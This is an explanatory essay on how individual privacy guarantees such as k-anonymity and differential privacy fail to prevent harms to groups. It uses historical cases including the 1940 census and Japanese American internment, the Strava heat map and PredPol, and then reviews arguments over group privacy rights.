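# Harms to groups that individual privacy guarantees do not prevent

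## What individual privacy guarantees promise

An individual privacy guarantee is a technical or legal promise to limit what others can learn about one person or link to that person. Hospitals, census offices and technology companies rely on such guarantees when they publish statistics, share records with researchers or train models on personal data. Anonymisation removes or blurs details that would reveal whose record is whose. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard from 2006, adds random noise so that no single record makes much difference to a published result. Data protection law generally regulates information about identifiable people.

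All of these guarantees are designed to protect individuals. They allow researchers, companies and governments to learn facts about whole populations, such as that smoking causes cancer or that one district has twice the diabetes rate of the next, and often exist to make that learning possible. They do not prevent an insurer, an employer or a police force from using such a fact against everyone it describes, which can be done without knowing a single name.

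### Hiding in a crowd

The oldest method is to delete names, addresses and identity numbers. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, did this to the records of about 135,000 employees and family members, then gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the governor's record in this data. She paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, so the hospital record with that birth date, sex and ZIP code was his.

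Weld's case was not unusual. Sweeney had calculated from 1990 census figures that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Statisticians call such a combination a quasi-identifier, meaning a set of details that can identify someone when an outsider joins them to another list.

Sweeney's remedy, developed with the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati, was k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times, so each record matches at least k minus 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less precise, such as by replacing an exact age with a ten-year range and removing the last digits of the ZIP code. If k is 4, someone who knows a neighbour's age, sex and address cannot narrow the search to fewer than four records.

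A k-anonymous table can reveal a person's diagnosis even when nobody can tell which record is theirs. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob and looks up the hospital's 4-anonymous table. She knows Bob's age, 31, and his ZIP code. Four records match, and all four patients have cancer, so Alice learns that Bob has cancer. The same paper roughly estimates that a table of 60,000 people with three possible diagnoses, coarsened into groups of five, would expose about 740 people in this way. Sweeney's own illustrative table, with k equal to 2, contains a matching pair of women who both have hypertension.

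The first repair, ℓ-diversity, requires every matching set to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, so a set in which everyone has cancer fails. In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) found this too weak. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus, and one matching set is half positive and half negative. The set is as diverse as two values allow, yet the apparent chance that any given person in it is positive has risen from 1% to 50%. Different values also give little protection if they mean similar things. If Bob's matching set contains a gastric ulcer, a case of gastritis and a stomach cancer, Alice can still infer that he has a stomach complaint. The second repair, t-closeness, therefore requires the distribution of sensitive values in each matching set to lie within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table.

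Li and colleagues justify that rule by splitting what an observer learns into stages. The observer starts with some belief about Bob, revises it on seeing the overall distribution of illness in the table, and revises it again on finding Bob's matching set. t-closeness limits only the last revision. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the earlier one unlimited because they regard the overall distribution as what makes the data worth publishing. They count a big shift at that stage in the table's favour, because it means the table has corrected a mistaken belief about the population. Even with t at zero, the strictest setting, anyone can read off the rate of illness in the table as a whole.

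### From Dalenius's goal to differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger guarantee, that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. This would also rule out inferences from group statistics, since a reader can learn something about each member of a population from its rate of illness.

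No useful database can meet the goal. Dwork proved this in *Differential Privacy* (2006) and gave an example. Suppose that exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little alone, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height. The attack works even if she is not in the database and is not Lithuanian.

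The general proof extends the example. A useful database gives some answers that its users could not have predicted. Somebody who knows the data can use those answers as a key to encrypt a secret about any person, then give the encrypted message to an attacker, who can read it only with access to the database. Such a message is contrived, but it shows that the problem is the goal itself, which no cleverer way of publishing can achieve. Dwork and Naor show in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the result holds under very general assumptions about the database, the violation and the use. Cryptographers do achieve the equivalent goal for secret messages, because the recipient holds a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Published statistics give the researcher and the attacker the same information, and the two may be the same person.

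Dwork's response was to replace the absolute promise with a relative one. Harmful disclosures may still happen, but hardly any more often because a given person took part. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Under this formula, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e to the power epsilon. The limit applies to increases and decreases alike, because the two data sets can swap places in the formula. A smaller epsilon means more noise and stronger protection. The factor is about 1.01 when epsilon is 0.01, about 1.11 when it is 0.1, and about 2.72 when it is 1. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) suggest values of epsilon between roughly 0.001 and 1 in *Differential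 Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers.

Randomised response, a survey method older than the definition, shows how randomness can satisfy it. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the method, which social scientists devised for questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A guilty respondent then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4, so an answer can shift the odds of guilt by a factor of at most three, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. A single "yes" therefore proves little, but over a large sample the effects of the coin flips nearly cancel out, and the researcher can estimate the fraction of respondents who are guilty. If that fraction is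 p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 31% say "yes", the best estimate is that 12% are guilty.

Differential privacy also protects against attacks that defeat older rules about publishing only totals and averages. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control* describes a department with one woman among its full professors. Anyone who can get the average salary of all the professors and the average for the men can calculate hers. Differential privacy obscures the difference between the two answers by adding noise on the scale of the largest effect one person could have on them. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and further analysis of the output cannot weaken it. Repeated analyses of the same people's data do weaken it, but predictably. For example, two analyses with epsilons of 0.01 and 0.02 together give a guarantee with an epsilon of 0.03.

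### A town of 10,000

Suppose 1,200 of a town's 10,000 residents have a certain illness, and the health department wants to publish the rate with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 1. One resident can change the number of patients by at most 1. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes the standard method for this case, which is to add noise to the count from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero) whose scale is 1 divided by epsilon. Here the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. More than 99% of the time it changes the count by fewer than five people, so the department divides by the known population and publishes a rate of 12.0%.

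If the department leaves out one resident who has the illness, the true count falls to 1,199. After the department adds the same kind of noise, the published rate is almost certainly still 12.0%.

The worst case for that resident is an attacker who knows the health of the other 9,999 people. The attacker would start by assuming a 12% chance that the resident is ill, and with an epsilon of 1 the noisy count could raise this to 27% at most. That is a looser limit than the word "guarantee" may suggest, and an epsilon of 1 is at the weak end of the range that Nissim and colleagues recommend. With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit drops to about 13%. The noise is then ten times as large, with a standard deviation of 14 people, but the published rate still falls between 11.75% and 12.25% about nine times in ten. The department can therefore make its promise to each resident far stronger and still publish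 an accurate rate for the town. The noise does much to hide the rate only in small communities. In a hamlet of 100 people, an error of 14 people would change the rate by 14 percentage points.

An insurer reads the figure, finds it higher than the one it used to set its current prices, and raises every premium in the town. The 8,800 residents without the illness pay more, and so does anyone who refused to let the department count them. The insurer has drawn a statistical inference, applying a pattern learned from many people to each person who fits it. It only needs to know where its customers live, and nobody has identified a patient or narrowed the search for one.

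The primer by Nissim and colleagues gives a similar example with dollar amounts. Gertrude, aged 65, pays $1,000 a year for a $100,000 life insurance policy because the insurer estimates that she has a 1% chance of dying within the year. A medical study that she does not take part in finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate of her risk to 2% and her premium to $2,000. If she had joined the study and the researchers had published its results with an epsilon of 0.01, the insurer's estimate could have risen to at most 2.02%, adding another $20 to her premium. Differential privacy limits that additional $20 but not the $1,000 increase that results from the study's finding about coffee drinkers.

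In the paper that introduced differential privacy, Dwork wrote, "We specifically aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups." The guarantee is therefore meant to weaken as groups grow. An epsilon guarantee for one record becomes k times epsilon for k records, a property known as group differential privacy. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not her data are in the study, and the same finding may also benefit her by leading her to quit. Dwork and Roth conclude that the smoker's information has not leaked, since the study would have reached its result without that person, but other scholars dispute that this kind of inference leaves privacy intact.

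The privacy protection worked as designed, even though the town's premiums are higher. The department published what it intended to publish, and each resident received the protection promised. Keeping the town's rate secret would have been a different task. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023) point out in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* that differential privacy protects individual records, not the properties of a data set as a whole. Some governments have considered such properties so dangerous that they stopped collecting the data. Lebanon's 1932 census revealed the balance between its religious communities, and the subject was so sensitive that the country held no other census for the rest of the century and beyond. Few would recommend that as a general policy, since doctors and planners often need the same facts that hurt a population in order to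 help it. It remains an open question whether harm from knowledge about a group is a privacy matter when nobody has identified any of its members, and what could protect people from that harm without losing too much of that knowledge.

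## How a group can be harmed when no member is identified

If any one resident of that town had refused to take part, the insurer would still have raised everyone's premiums. This suggests a test for group harm, meaning a setback that people suffer as members of a group because of knowledge about the group, whether or not any member is identified. The test is whether the harm would still have happened if one member's record had been removed from the data and nothing else had changed. If it would have, no matter whose record was removed, then no individual guarantee could have prevented it. Even differential privacy only keeps a result close to what it would have been without any one person's record.

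The test covers one record at a time. If all 10,000 residents had refused together, the health department would have had no rate to publish. A group can therefore sometimes protect itself when none of its members can do so alone. Removing one person hardly changes a count of 300 but reduces a count of one to zero, and the same table may contain both counts.

A harm can pass the test without being a wrong. Hermann Habermann, a former deputy director of the US Census Bureau, argued that when governments use statistics to make decisions, some people inevitably gain and others lose. In *Discussion*, their 2006 reply, Anderson and Seltzer agree and see no special ethical problem in the ordinary division of public money. They object when officials use census tables to target people by race or ancestry, because this treats group membership as a sign of disloyalty.

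### Five kinds of harm

Physical targeting is the use of knowledge about where a group lives or gathers to attack, detain or expel its members. Unequal treatment includes the town's higher premiums, heavier policing and poorer services. Stigma makes other people think less of a group. Chen and Ohrimenko give the example of a hospital that wants to share treatment data but hide the overall make-up of its patients, so that nobody makes unfounded claims linking a disease to certain demographic groups.

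Manipulation is using knowledge about a group's fears or habits to steer its members' choices, for instance through advertising. The fifth kind is loss of control over the group's own affairs. For example, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, gave blood for diabetes research, and researchers used it to study other questions. Losing control in this way can wrong a group even if nobody becomes poorer or less safe.

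### Japanese Americans and the 1940 census

During the Second World War, the US government forced more than 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes and confined them in camps. In the four states most affected, nearly two-thirds of the Japanese population had been born in the United States.

Census tables helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans. According to Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, the Census Bureau issued its first special figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In January 1942 it supplied counts for census tracts, which are roughly neighbourhoods. In late February it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to assist the army. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The War Department's *Japanese Evacuation from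 the West Coast* (1943) lists twelve statistical bulletins that the army's civil administration drew from the bureau's tables, several of which covered areas smaller than a county. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, Raymond Okamura's statement to a federal commission on the internment, quotes another passage of that report, in which the department called the 1940 census its "most important single source of information" before the removal.

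Seltzer and Anderson call such tables mesodata: counts for areas small enough to guide a field operation. They contrast these with macrodata, such as state or national totals, and microdata, which are records of individual people. The boundary depends on the place and the purpose. A small village's total may be enough to direct soldiers there, but directing them within a large city requires figures by tract or block. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that the 1942 release identified nobody but showed on which blocks the authorities were most likely to find Japanese Americans.

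For most of those people, one missing record would have made no difference, since Los Angeles County alone had 36,866 residents of Japanese ancestry. Modern methods of adding noise to the counts would not have helped them much either. If 40 Japanese Americans had lived on a block and the bureau had published the count with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1, the published figure would have been between 35 and 45 more than 99% of the time, and the army would have gone to the same block. But the War Department's tables also list a single person of Japanese ancestry in Lake County, California, and give that person's citizenship status. Differential privacy could have hidden whether anyone of Japanese ancestry lived there.

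No one can prove how much the removal depended on the census. President Roosevelt ordered it despite the doubts of some of his own officials, including FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, and the army might have carried it out with worse information. The best evidence that the tables mattered concerns speed. Anderson and Seltzer quote a memo that John Franklin Carter, an adviser to Roosevelt, wrote in November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor. Carter asked for county figures from the census because each district was already compiling its own, which took "a terrible lot of work". The government could have found these communities without the Census Bureau, but more slowly. Seltzer and Anderson argue that such a delay is worthwhile because an abuse carried out with poorer data may be shorter and reach fewer people.

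The legal dispute was over whether the census law of 1929 prohibited harm to a group. The law said that nobody could use the information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it concerned. Vincent Barabba, who directed the bureau in 1980, argued that this did not forbid using aggregate statistics against a group, provided that the tables disclosed no individual's identity. Okamura replied that the aggregates had been enough to carry out a plan thoroughly detrimental to the people counted in them.

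The bureau disclosed individual records too. Its wartime director, J. C. Capt, lobbied to lift the confidentiality rules, and the Second War Powers Act did so in March 1942. For decades the bureau said it had never disclosed names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that in 2007 Anderson and Seltzer disproved this with memos from the Commerce Department. In August 1943 the Treasury asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days. The historians found no record of this happening elsewhere, though Seltzer thought the quick response suggested an established routine. It is unclear whether the Secret Service then watched anybody on the list.

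The West Coast removal was largely a group harm because counts helped the army plan a sweep of whole neighbourhoods. Names would have been more useful afterwards, for finding people who had escaped the sweep. The Washington list, in contrast, disclosed information about individuals.

### When one missing record could save a life

Harm to a group can still depend on individual records. Before the German occupation, Dutch officials had set up a comprehensive population register, designed to follow each resident from birth to death. By early 1941 the head of the registration office had used it to create registers of Jews and Gypsies, which helped the occupiers find and deport them. Seltzer and Anderson report that 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France.

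Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries who were living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that, unlike most Dutch Jews, the refugees avoided registration. If so, staying off the register could save a person's life, and the test for group harm excludes such cases. The Nazis persecuted Jews as a group, but the register was useful to them because it listed individuals, and strict limits on individual records would have obstructed them.

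Until the genocide of 1994, local offices running Rwanda's population register produced monthly population counts by ethnicity and annual lists of residents that gave each person's ethnicity. The killers used information from the register to plan and carry out the killings. Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that researchers had not yet established the register's role in detail, so it is hard to say how much the counts and the lists each contributed.

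### Arab Americans after September 11

A later American case involved no names. In 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained documents showing that the Census Bureau had prepared two sets of tables on Arab Americans for the Department of Homeland Security. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* describes both sets. The first listed cities of at least 10,000 people in which 1,000 or more reported Arab ancestry. The second ran to more than a thousand pages and gave numbers by ZIP code, divided into categories such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Palestinian. The figures were estimates because they came from a questionnaire that only a sample of households received.

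A customs official had explained in an email that the figures would help choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency. In *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, El-Badry and Swanson (2007) ask why this required figures for ZIP codes and for cities without airports, and why signs would be needed in Arabic when 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. Anderson and Seltzer call the explanation "patently absurd". The bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, gave a more innocent account, saying that a junior Homeland Security employee could not work the bureau's public website and asked a junior colleague at the bureau for help. His account could be true even if the explanation about signs was false, since an employee who needed help with the website may still have wanted the figures for another purpose.

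Neither EPIC nor El-Badry and Swanson link any arrest, interview or raid to the tables, so the case does not show physical targeting. It does show that a security agency could learn where an ethnic group lived without breaking any confidentiality law. The documented consequence was distrust, and civil rights and Arab American organisations protested. The bureau announced that it would no longer help law enforcement or intelligence agencies with tables on ethnic groups and other sensitive populations, but anybody who could use the website could still produce the tables.

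### Maps of where people move

A map of people's movements can reveal a group without identifying any of its members. In late 2017 Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' combined activity without their names. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed military bases. In parts of Afghanistan and Syria few local people used the app, so the exercise routes of foreign soldiers stood out against the map's dark background. Later that year the US Defense Department barred personnel in operational areas from using the location features of their devices. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the map.

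An individual privacy guarantee could have prevented only some of the harm from Strava's map. On a large base, many soldiers ran the same routes, so the map would have looked the same without any one of them. At a remote outpost, one frequent runner could have revealed the perimeter, and an individual guarantee with enough noise would have hidden it. Other features of the app let users find the names of people who had run a particular route, which was an ordinary disclosure about individuals.

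Aid organisations face a similar problem with data they collect to protect people. In *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, Nathaniel Raymond, a human rights investigator, proposes the term "demographically identifiable information" for any data, individual or aggregate, that someone can use to classify, locate or track a group by a trait such as ethnicity, religion, health or occupation. Census tables and satellite images can qualify, often depending on what other data is available, so an organisation that checks only its own files may miss the danger.

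Raymond illustrates this with an invented case. A charity lets a United Nations agency publish a map of the fastest-growing camps for displaced persons, with a centre for former child soldiers left off. Another agency writes on its blog that it helps such children at the camp with the largest influx, which it does not name. An armed group uses the map and the blog post to identify the camp, attacks it and abducts the children. Neither publication named or located a child, and leaving out any one child's record would not have changed the outcome.

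Another chapter in the same book describes a hypothetical besieged Syrian town. In the first week 5% of the residents flee, nearly all from one religious community, and in the second week another 10% with similar characteristics follow. An army that sees this pattern could predict what kind of residents will leave in the third week and change its operations, without knowing which individuals will go.

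Both stories are hypothetical, and Raymond's chapter documents no injury caused by aid data in this way. Raymond was the first director of operations of the Satellite Sentinel Project, which combined satellite images with reports from the ground between 2010 and 2012 to warn of attacks on civilians in Sudan and South Sudan. The project tracked the location, size and movement of civilian populations as well as armed forces. It used satellites because its staff could not safely reach the civilians, which also meant they could not ask for consent. Raymond calls this the "consent paradox" and says the effects of such work on the communities it is meant to help are largely unknown and often impossible to measure.

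The same methods also have benefits. *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher* describes how researchers at Yale compared satellite images with online footage and local news reports to document mass killings in a city that aid workers could not enter. A ban on all demographically identifiable information would have prevented this work too. Raymond instead recommends that organisations working in the same place coordinate why and how they collect data, because the danger comes from combining their data, and that they halt a project if they cannot reasonably foresee its harms.

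### Predicting crime by place

Place-based policing software treats everyone in an area alike, regardless of what they have done. PredPol, an American product, used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where more would happen, and marked those areas as squares 500 feet across for officers to patrol. It used no names or data on race.

In 2021 journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo published an audit of 5.9 million of PredPol's crime predictions for 38 American cities and counties, found on an unsecured server. They matched the predicted locations with census figures for the surrounding blocks. Within most jurisdictions, the areas with the most predictions had larger shares of Black, Latino and poor residents than those with the fewest, and some mostly white neighbourhoods went years without a single prediction. The company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, disputed the analysis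 and defended its reliance on crimes that victims had reported to the police.

The audit is strong evidence of where the software directed police attention, but much weaker evidence of what police did as a result. The journalists could not establish whether officers followed the predictions, or whether a prediction led to any particular stop or arrest. They also could not easily separate biased prediction from real differences in crime, because reported crime depends partly on who calls the police and where officers already patrol.

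One burglary report might shift a single day's square, but it could not produce a years-long pattern across a neighbourhood. If heavier patrols followed, they were a group harm of the second kind, unequal treatment, and a resident who had never appeared in a police file was as exposed to them as anyone else. A ban on profiling individuals, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, does not obviously cover a system that scores places.

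### Groups missing from the data

Hiding facts about a group can also hurt it. Lebanon's 1932 census found a narrow Christian majority. When the country became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed to give Christians six seats in parliament for every five given to Muslims and to reserve the highest offices for particular communities. As the population changed, a new census would have threatened that arrangement, and no government held one. The ratio lasted until 1989, when an agreement near the end of a fifteen-year civil war made the shares equal.

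The published 1932 totals revealed information only about groups, since no single household could have altered the balance. It is much harder to say what harm the figures did, because the war had many causes and it was politicians who chose to divide power by religion. The refusal to count again also did harm, because it left Muslim communities that believed they had outgrown their share of power without official figures to prove it.

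Funding often depends on the census count as well. Suppose a government pays a clinic $100 a year for each counted member of a minority of 2,000 people. If one member avoids the census, the clinic loses $100. If 600 avoid it, the clinic loses $60,000 of its $200,000, and the 1,400 who answered share the loss. This is the reverse of group harm because it results from missing information about the group. As with group harm, one person's decision makes almost no difference.

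El-Badry and Swanson fear that misuse of data leads to this kind of neglect. They argue that the Arab American tables damaged trust, that distrustful people do not answer the census, and that the resulting errors cause more disputes and distrust. They did not measure whether Arab Americans became less likely to respond. Their most extreme example is the Netherlands, where public distrust led the government to postpone the 1981 census indefinitely.

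Some countries have decided that certain facts are too dangerous to record. Shortly after the Second World War, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, and a 1978 French law banned computer storage of personal data revealing racial origins. Seltzer and Anderson call this the ultimate safeguard but give two reasons for caution. First, nobody can be sure in advance which facts persecutors will want, since some have targeted people for living in cities or being able to read. Second, in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed ethnicity questions, because programmes to redress past discrimination need the figures.

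Francis Walker, who ran the 1870 American census, wanted it to include all Native Americans and complained that the government counted cattle and horses but left these people out. While his staff were still compiling the results, he also served as commissioner of Indian affairs. In that role he favoured moving tribes onto reservations, by force if necessary.

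## Which groups count, and whether a group can hold a right to privacy

The tribes that Walker wanted on reservations had leaders, and the United States had signed hundreds of treaties with them. Japanese Americans in 1942 knew that the army was removing people like them, but nobody had the authority to speak for them all. People living inside one of PredPol's 500-foot squares generally did not know that the square existed. Knowledge about a group could hurt people in all three cases. It is less obvious that all three groups could have a right to privacy, meaning a claim by a group, or by people as its members, to limit what others learn about it or do with that knowledge. (Group differential privacy, despite its name, is not a right of this kind.)

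### Three kinds of group

An organised collective, such as a tribe or a trade union, can make decisions and announce them. An ascribed category, such as an ethnicity or everyone with a certain diagnosis, is a set of people whom society classes together, and most of them know they belong to it. An algorithmic group is a set of people whom a model sorts together. The group often has no name, and its members often don't know it exists.

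| | Boundaries | Awareness | Spokesperson | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised collective | Set by its own rules | Yes | Yes | Many, though members may disagree |
| Ascribed category | Often disputed | Usually | Only for those who join an association | Some, mainly in how others treat them |
| Algorithmic group | Exact, but hidden and quick to change | Rarely | None | Perhaps none beyond avoiding bad treatment |

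The algorithmic group has the sharpest boundary, because software computes exactly who is in it. But usually only the software's owner can look up the membership, and the next update may change it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that one person may belong to a thousand such groups at once. Lanah Kammourieh and others write in a chapter of Taylor and colleagues' book that even the analyst may overlook a group, for instance when unrepresentative data lead a system to treat some people differently and nobody checks.

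Some organisations speak for ascribed categories. Patients' associations, for example, lobby for people with diabetes, but they cannot bind patients who never joined. In 1942 the Japanese American Citizens League urged Japanese Americans to cooperate with their forced removal from the West Coast. The league admitted only citizens, so it excluded the immigrant generation, whom American law barred from naturalising. Many people in the camps resented the league for claiming to represent them.

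A group can also change from one kind to another. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the example of a class action over Electrolux clothes dryers that allegedly caught fire when lint built up inside. Anyone who had bought certain models between 2002 and 2011 could be eligible for settlement benefits. These buyers had little in common and had never met, but lawyers could negotiate for them once the lawsuit defined them as a class.

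### The argument for a group right

Two earlier writers used similar language for more modest ideas. In 1976 the American legal scholar Edward Bloustein defended a "right to huddle", meaning people's interest in sharing confidences with others they choose, such as a spouse or a lawyer. The right belonged to the individuals, not to the group they formed.

The Dutch philosopher Anton Vedder came closer to addressing the problem of the town's insurance premiums. In *KDD: The Challenge to Individualism* (1999; KDD is an early name for data mining), he proposed "categorical privacy". It concerns information that comes from people's personal lives and no longer carries their names once analysts combine it, but can still harm members of a category much as a personal disclosure would. Vedder observed that a profile can be true of a group without being true of each member, as with the town's 12% rate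 of illness. However, categorical privacy was still meant to protect individuals.

Floridi went further and gave the right to the group itself. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Profiling targets groups more than individuals.
2. Some interests belong to a group as a whole and not to its members one by one.
3. Therefore a group can itself hold a right to privacy.

*Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (Floridi, 2014) supports the first premise by pointing out that people who use data, whether friendly or hostile, often want to know who attends a certain mosque, or who has been to a hospital licensed to carry out abortions, and have no interest in any particular person. Floridi compares most people to sardines. Each sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fisherman wants the shoal, so it is the shoal that needs protection.

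In a longer chapter in the collection by Taylor and colleagues, Floridi argues that nobody needs to list every possible group before groups can have rights. He is answering the objection that groups are not real enough to have rights, since a town of 10,000 people contains 2 to the power of 10,000 possible groups, too many for any legislature to give rights to them all. If a retailer wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford, its purpose determines which facts matter, and those facts determine who is in the group. By profiling these women, the retailer has created a group that could object. The other possible groups can be ignored until somebody has a reason to pick them out.

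For the second premise, Floridi imagines moving a small library. Each book has an author, but the pile of books does not. The pile can burn because each book can, and it is too heavy for one person to lift even though each book is light. Some group rights are like the pile's ability to burn. A California law lets minors delete things they have posted online, and minors as a group have this right only because each minor does. Other group rights are like the pile's weight. A nation has a right to self-determination that no citizen holds alone, and Floridi thinks the mourners at a family's private funeral jointly hold a right to be undisturbed.

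He also needs to explain why such a right would be a right to *privacy*. He holds that information about a person or group is part of what makes them who they are, as memories and customs are, so taking it without consent is more like kidnapping than trespassing. This is plausible for a family or a religious community, but much less plausible for people whose only connection is that they scroll through a web page at the same speed.

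Michele Loi and Markus Christen's *Two Concepts of Group Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of "group privacy". The first, named after the saying "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas", concerns secrets that members share with each other and keep from outsiders. The second, inferential privacy, concerns what outsiders can infer about people who share a feature. Outsiders learn a group's secrets only if somebody reveals them or spies on the group, but they can infer facts that nobody has leaked and that the members may not know themselves.

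Bloustein's huddle and Floridi's funeral are examples of shared secrets, while Vedder's categories and the town's premiums are examples of inference. Floridi's first premise is most convincing for groups that others profile by inference, but his best examples for the second are groups with secrets or a government of their own. His conclusion follows only for groups that fit both descriptions. Dog owners probably don't, but the Havasupai probably do, because the tribe has a government and researchers drew conclusions about its people as a whole.

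An unlimited right to inferential privacy would also be far too strong. It would let smokers as a group forbid anyone to find out that smoking causes cancer. Anyone proposing a workable version has to specify which inferences, or which uses of them, are wrong.

Floridi also argues that even if a group's privacy is only the sum of its members' privacy, the law should protect groups because that is sometimes the only way to protect the people in them.

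### Objections to the argument

The lawyer Alessandro Mantelero doubts that people grouped by a profile want the same thing. A news website might class some readers as male conservative sports fans and choose their articles accordingly. One of these readers may like the result, another may not care, a third may be a woman the site has misclassified, and a fourth may fit the description but not want personalised news. A right held by the group as a whole could not serve all four.

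Their only common interest may be in not having been grouped. The legal scholar Bart van der Sloot compares this with "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which children claim that they should never have been born. He doubts that the comparison helps much. Governments cannot make policy without sorting people into groups, and the same profile can hurt or help. A list of Jewish institutions is dangerous in some hands, but the police need one to guard those institutions.

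Group rights also require someone to decide who is in the group. For an ethnic group, this might mean an official definition or even a list of members, and the Dutch population register showed how dangerous such a list can become. Defining membership would also press people with mixed or changing identities to choose one. Floridi wants privacy to leave groups free to remake themselves, but a right that depends on fixed membership would make this harder.

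An algorithmic group could not claim or waive a right to privacy, even if its members agreed, because it cannot meet, vote or hire a lawyer. Helm (2016), in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, points out that people who do not know they have been grouped cannot contest what happens to them as a result.

Defenders of group rights can reply that babies cannot claim their rights either, yet still have them. Dara Hallinan and Paul de Hert suggest something similar for people who unknowingly share a genetic trait: the law could treat them like people who lack legal capacity, and an independent organisation could act for them. This is a good answer to the claim that a right-holder must be able to speak. The comparison with children works less well when group members want opposite things, because a child's guardian has only one child's interests to consider. If an outside body has to enforce the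 protection anyway, legislators could impose a duty on whoever uses the data without giving the group a right.

Organised collectives can speak for themselves, but the legal theorist Ugo Pagallo warns that group rights may favour the many over vulnerable people within the group. Community leaders with a veto over research, for example, could block a study of domestic violence that many women in the community want. The history of family privacy supports this concern, since the husband and father traditionally spoke for the household, and feminist scholars have long objected that the privacy of the home helped to hide abuse.

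Powerful groups might also benefit more than weak ones. The European Court of Human Rights long held that normally only human beings could rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, home and correspondence. In 2002 it made an exception for companies' business premises, ruling in favor of French road-building firms whose offices inspectors had searched during an inquiry into collusion over contracts.

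### Whether individual rights are enough

The simplest alternative is to leave the right with individuals. Van der Sloot's survey of the court's decisions offers evidence of how well this works. He accepts that individual rights work fairly well when a bank refuses someone a loan because of a group profile, since that person has suffered a definite harm and can sue. But they work badly against the making of the profile, which may affect thousands of people slightly without singling anyone out.

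In one case, applicants from Bulgaria complained that the 1992 census form did not mention a Macedonian ethnic origin. In 1996 the commission that screened cases for the court rejected the complaint because no applicant had shown that the omission had direct practical consequences for their own life. The applicants alleged an injury to the recognition of a whole minority, but the commission would consider only what had happened to each of them.

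But the court has sometimes interpreted individual claims more broadly. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it allowed people to challenge a secret surveillance law without proof that anyone had spied on them, since secrecy made such proof nearly impossible. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), a case about books describing Roma people, it accepted that negative stereotypes of a group can become bad enough to affect its members' private lives. The applicant, Mustafa Aksu, lost, and he could bring the complaint only as an individual Roma man, not on behalf of the Roma.

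The court went further in April 2024. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, an association of older women and four individual women complained that weak climate policy endangered them. The judges ruled that none of the four had shown that climate change affected her severely enough to bring a case under Article 8, but they let the association bring one, and it won. They tied the ruling to the special nature of climate change, so it does not give people in a marketing profile a way to bring a case. But it weakens the argument that a human rights court cannot hear an organisation when no single member has a strong enough claim. Still, the women knew they were at risk and had formed an association, which members of an algorithmic group can rarely do.

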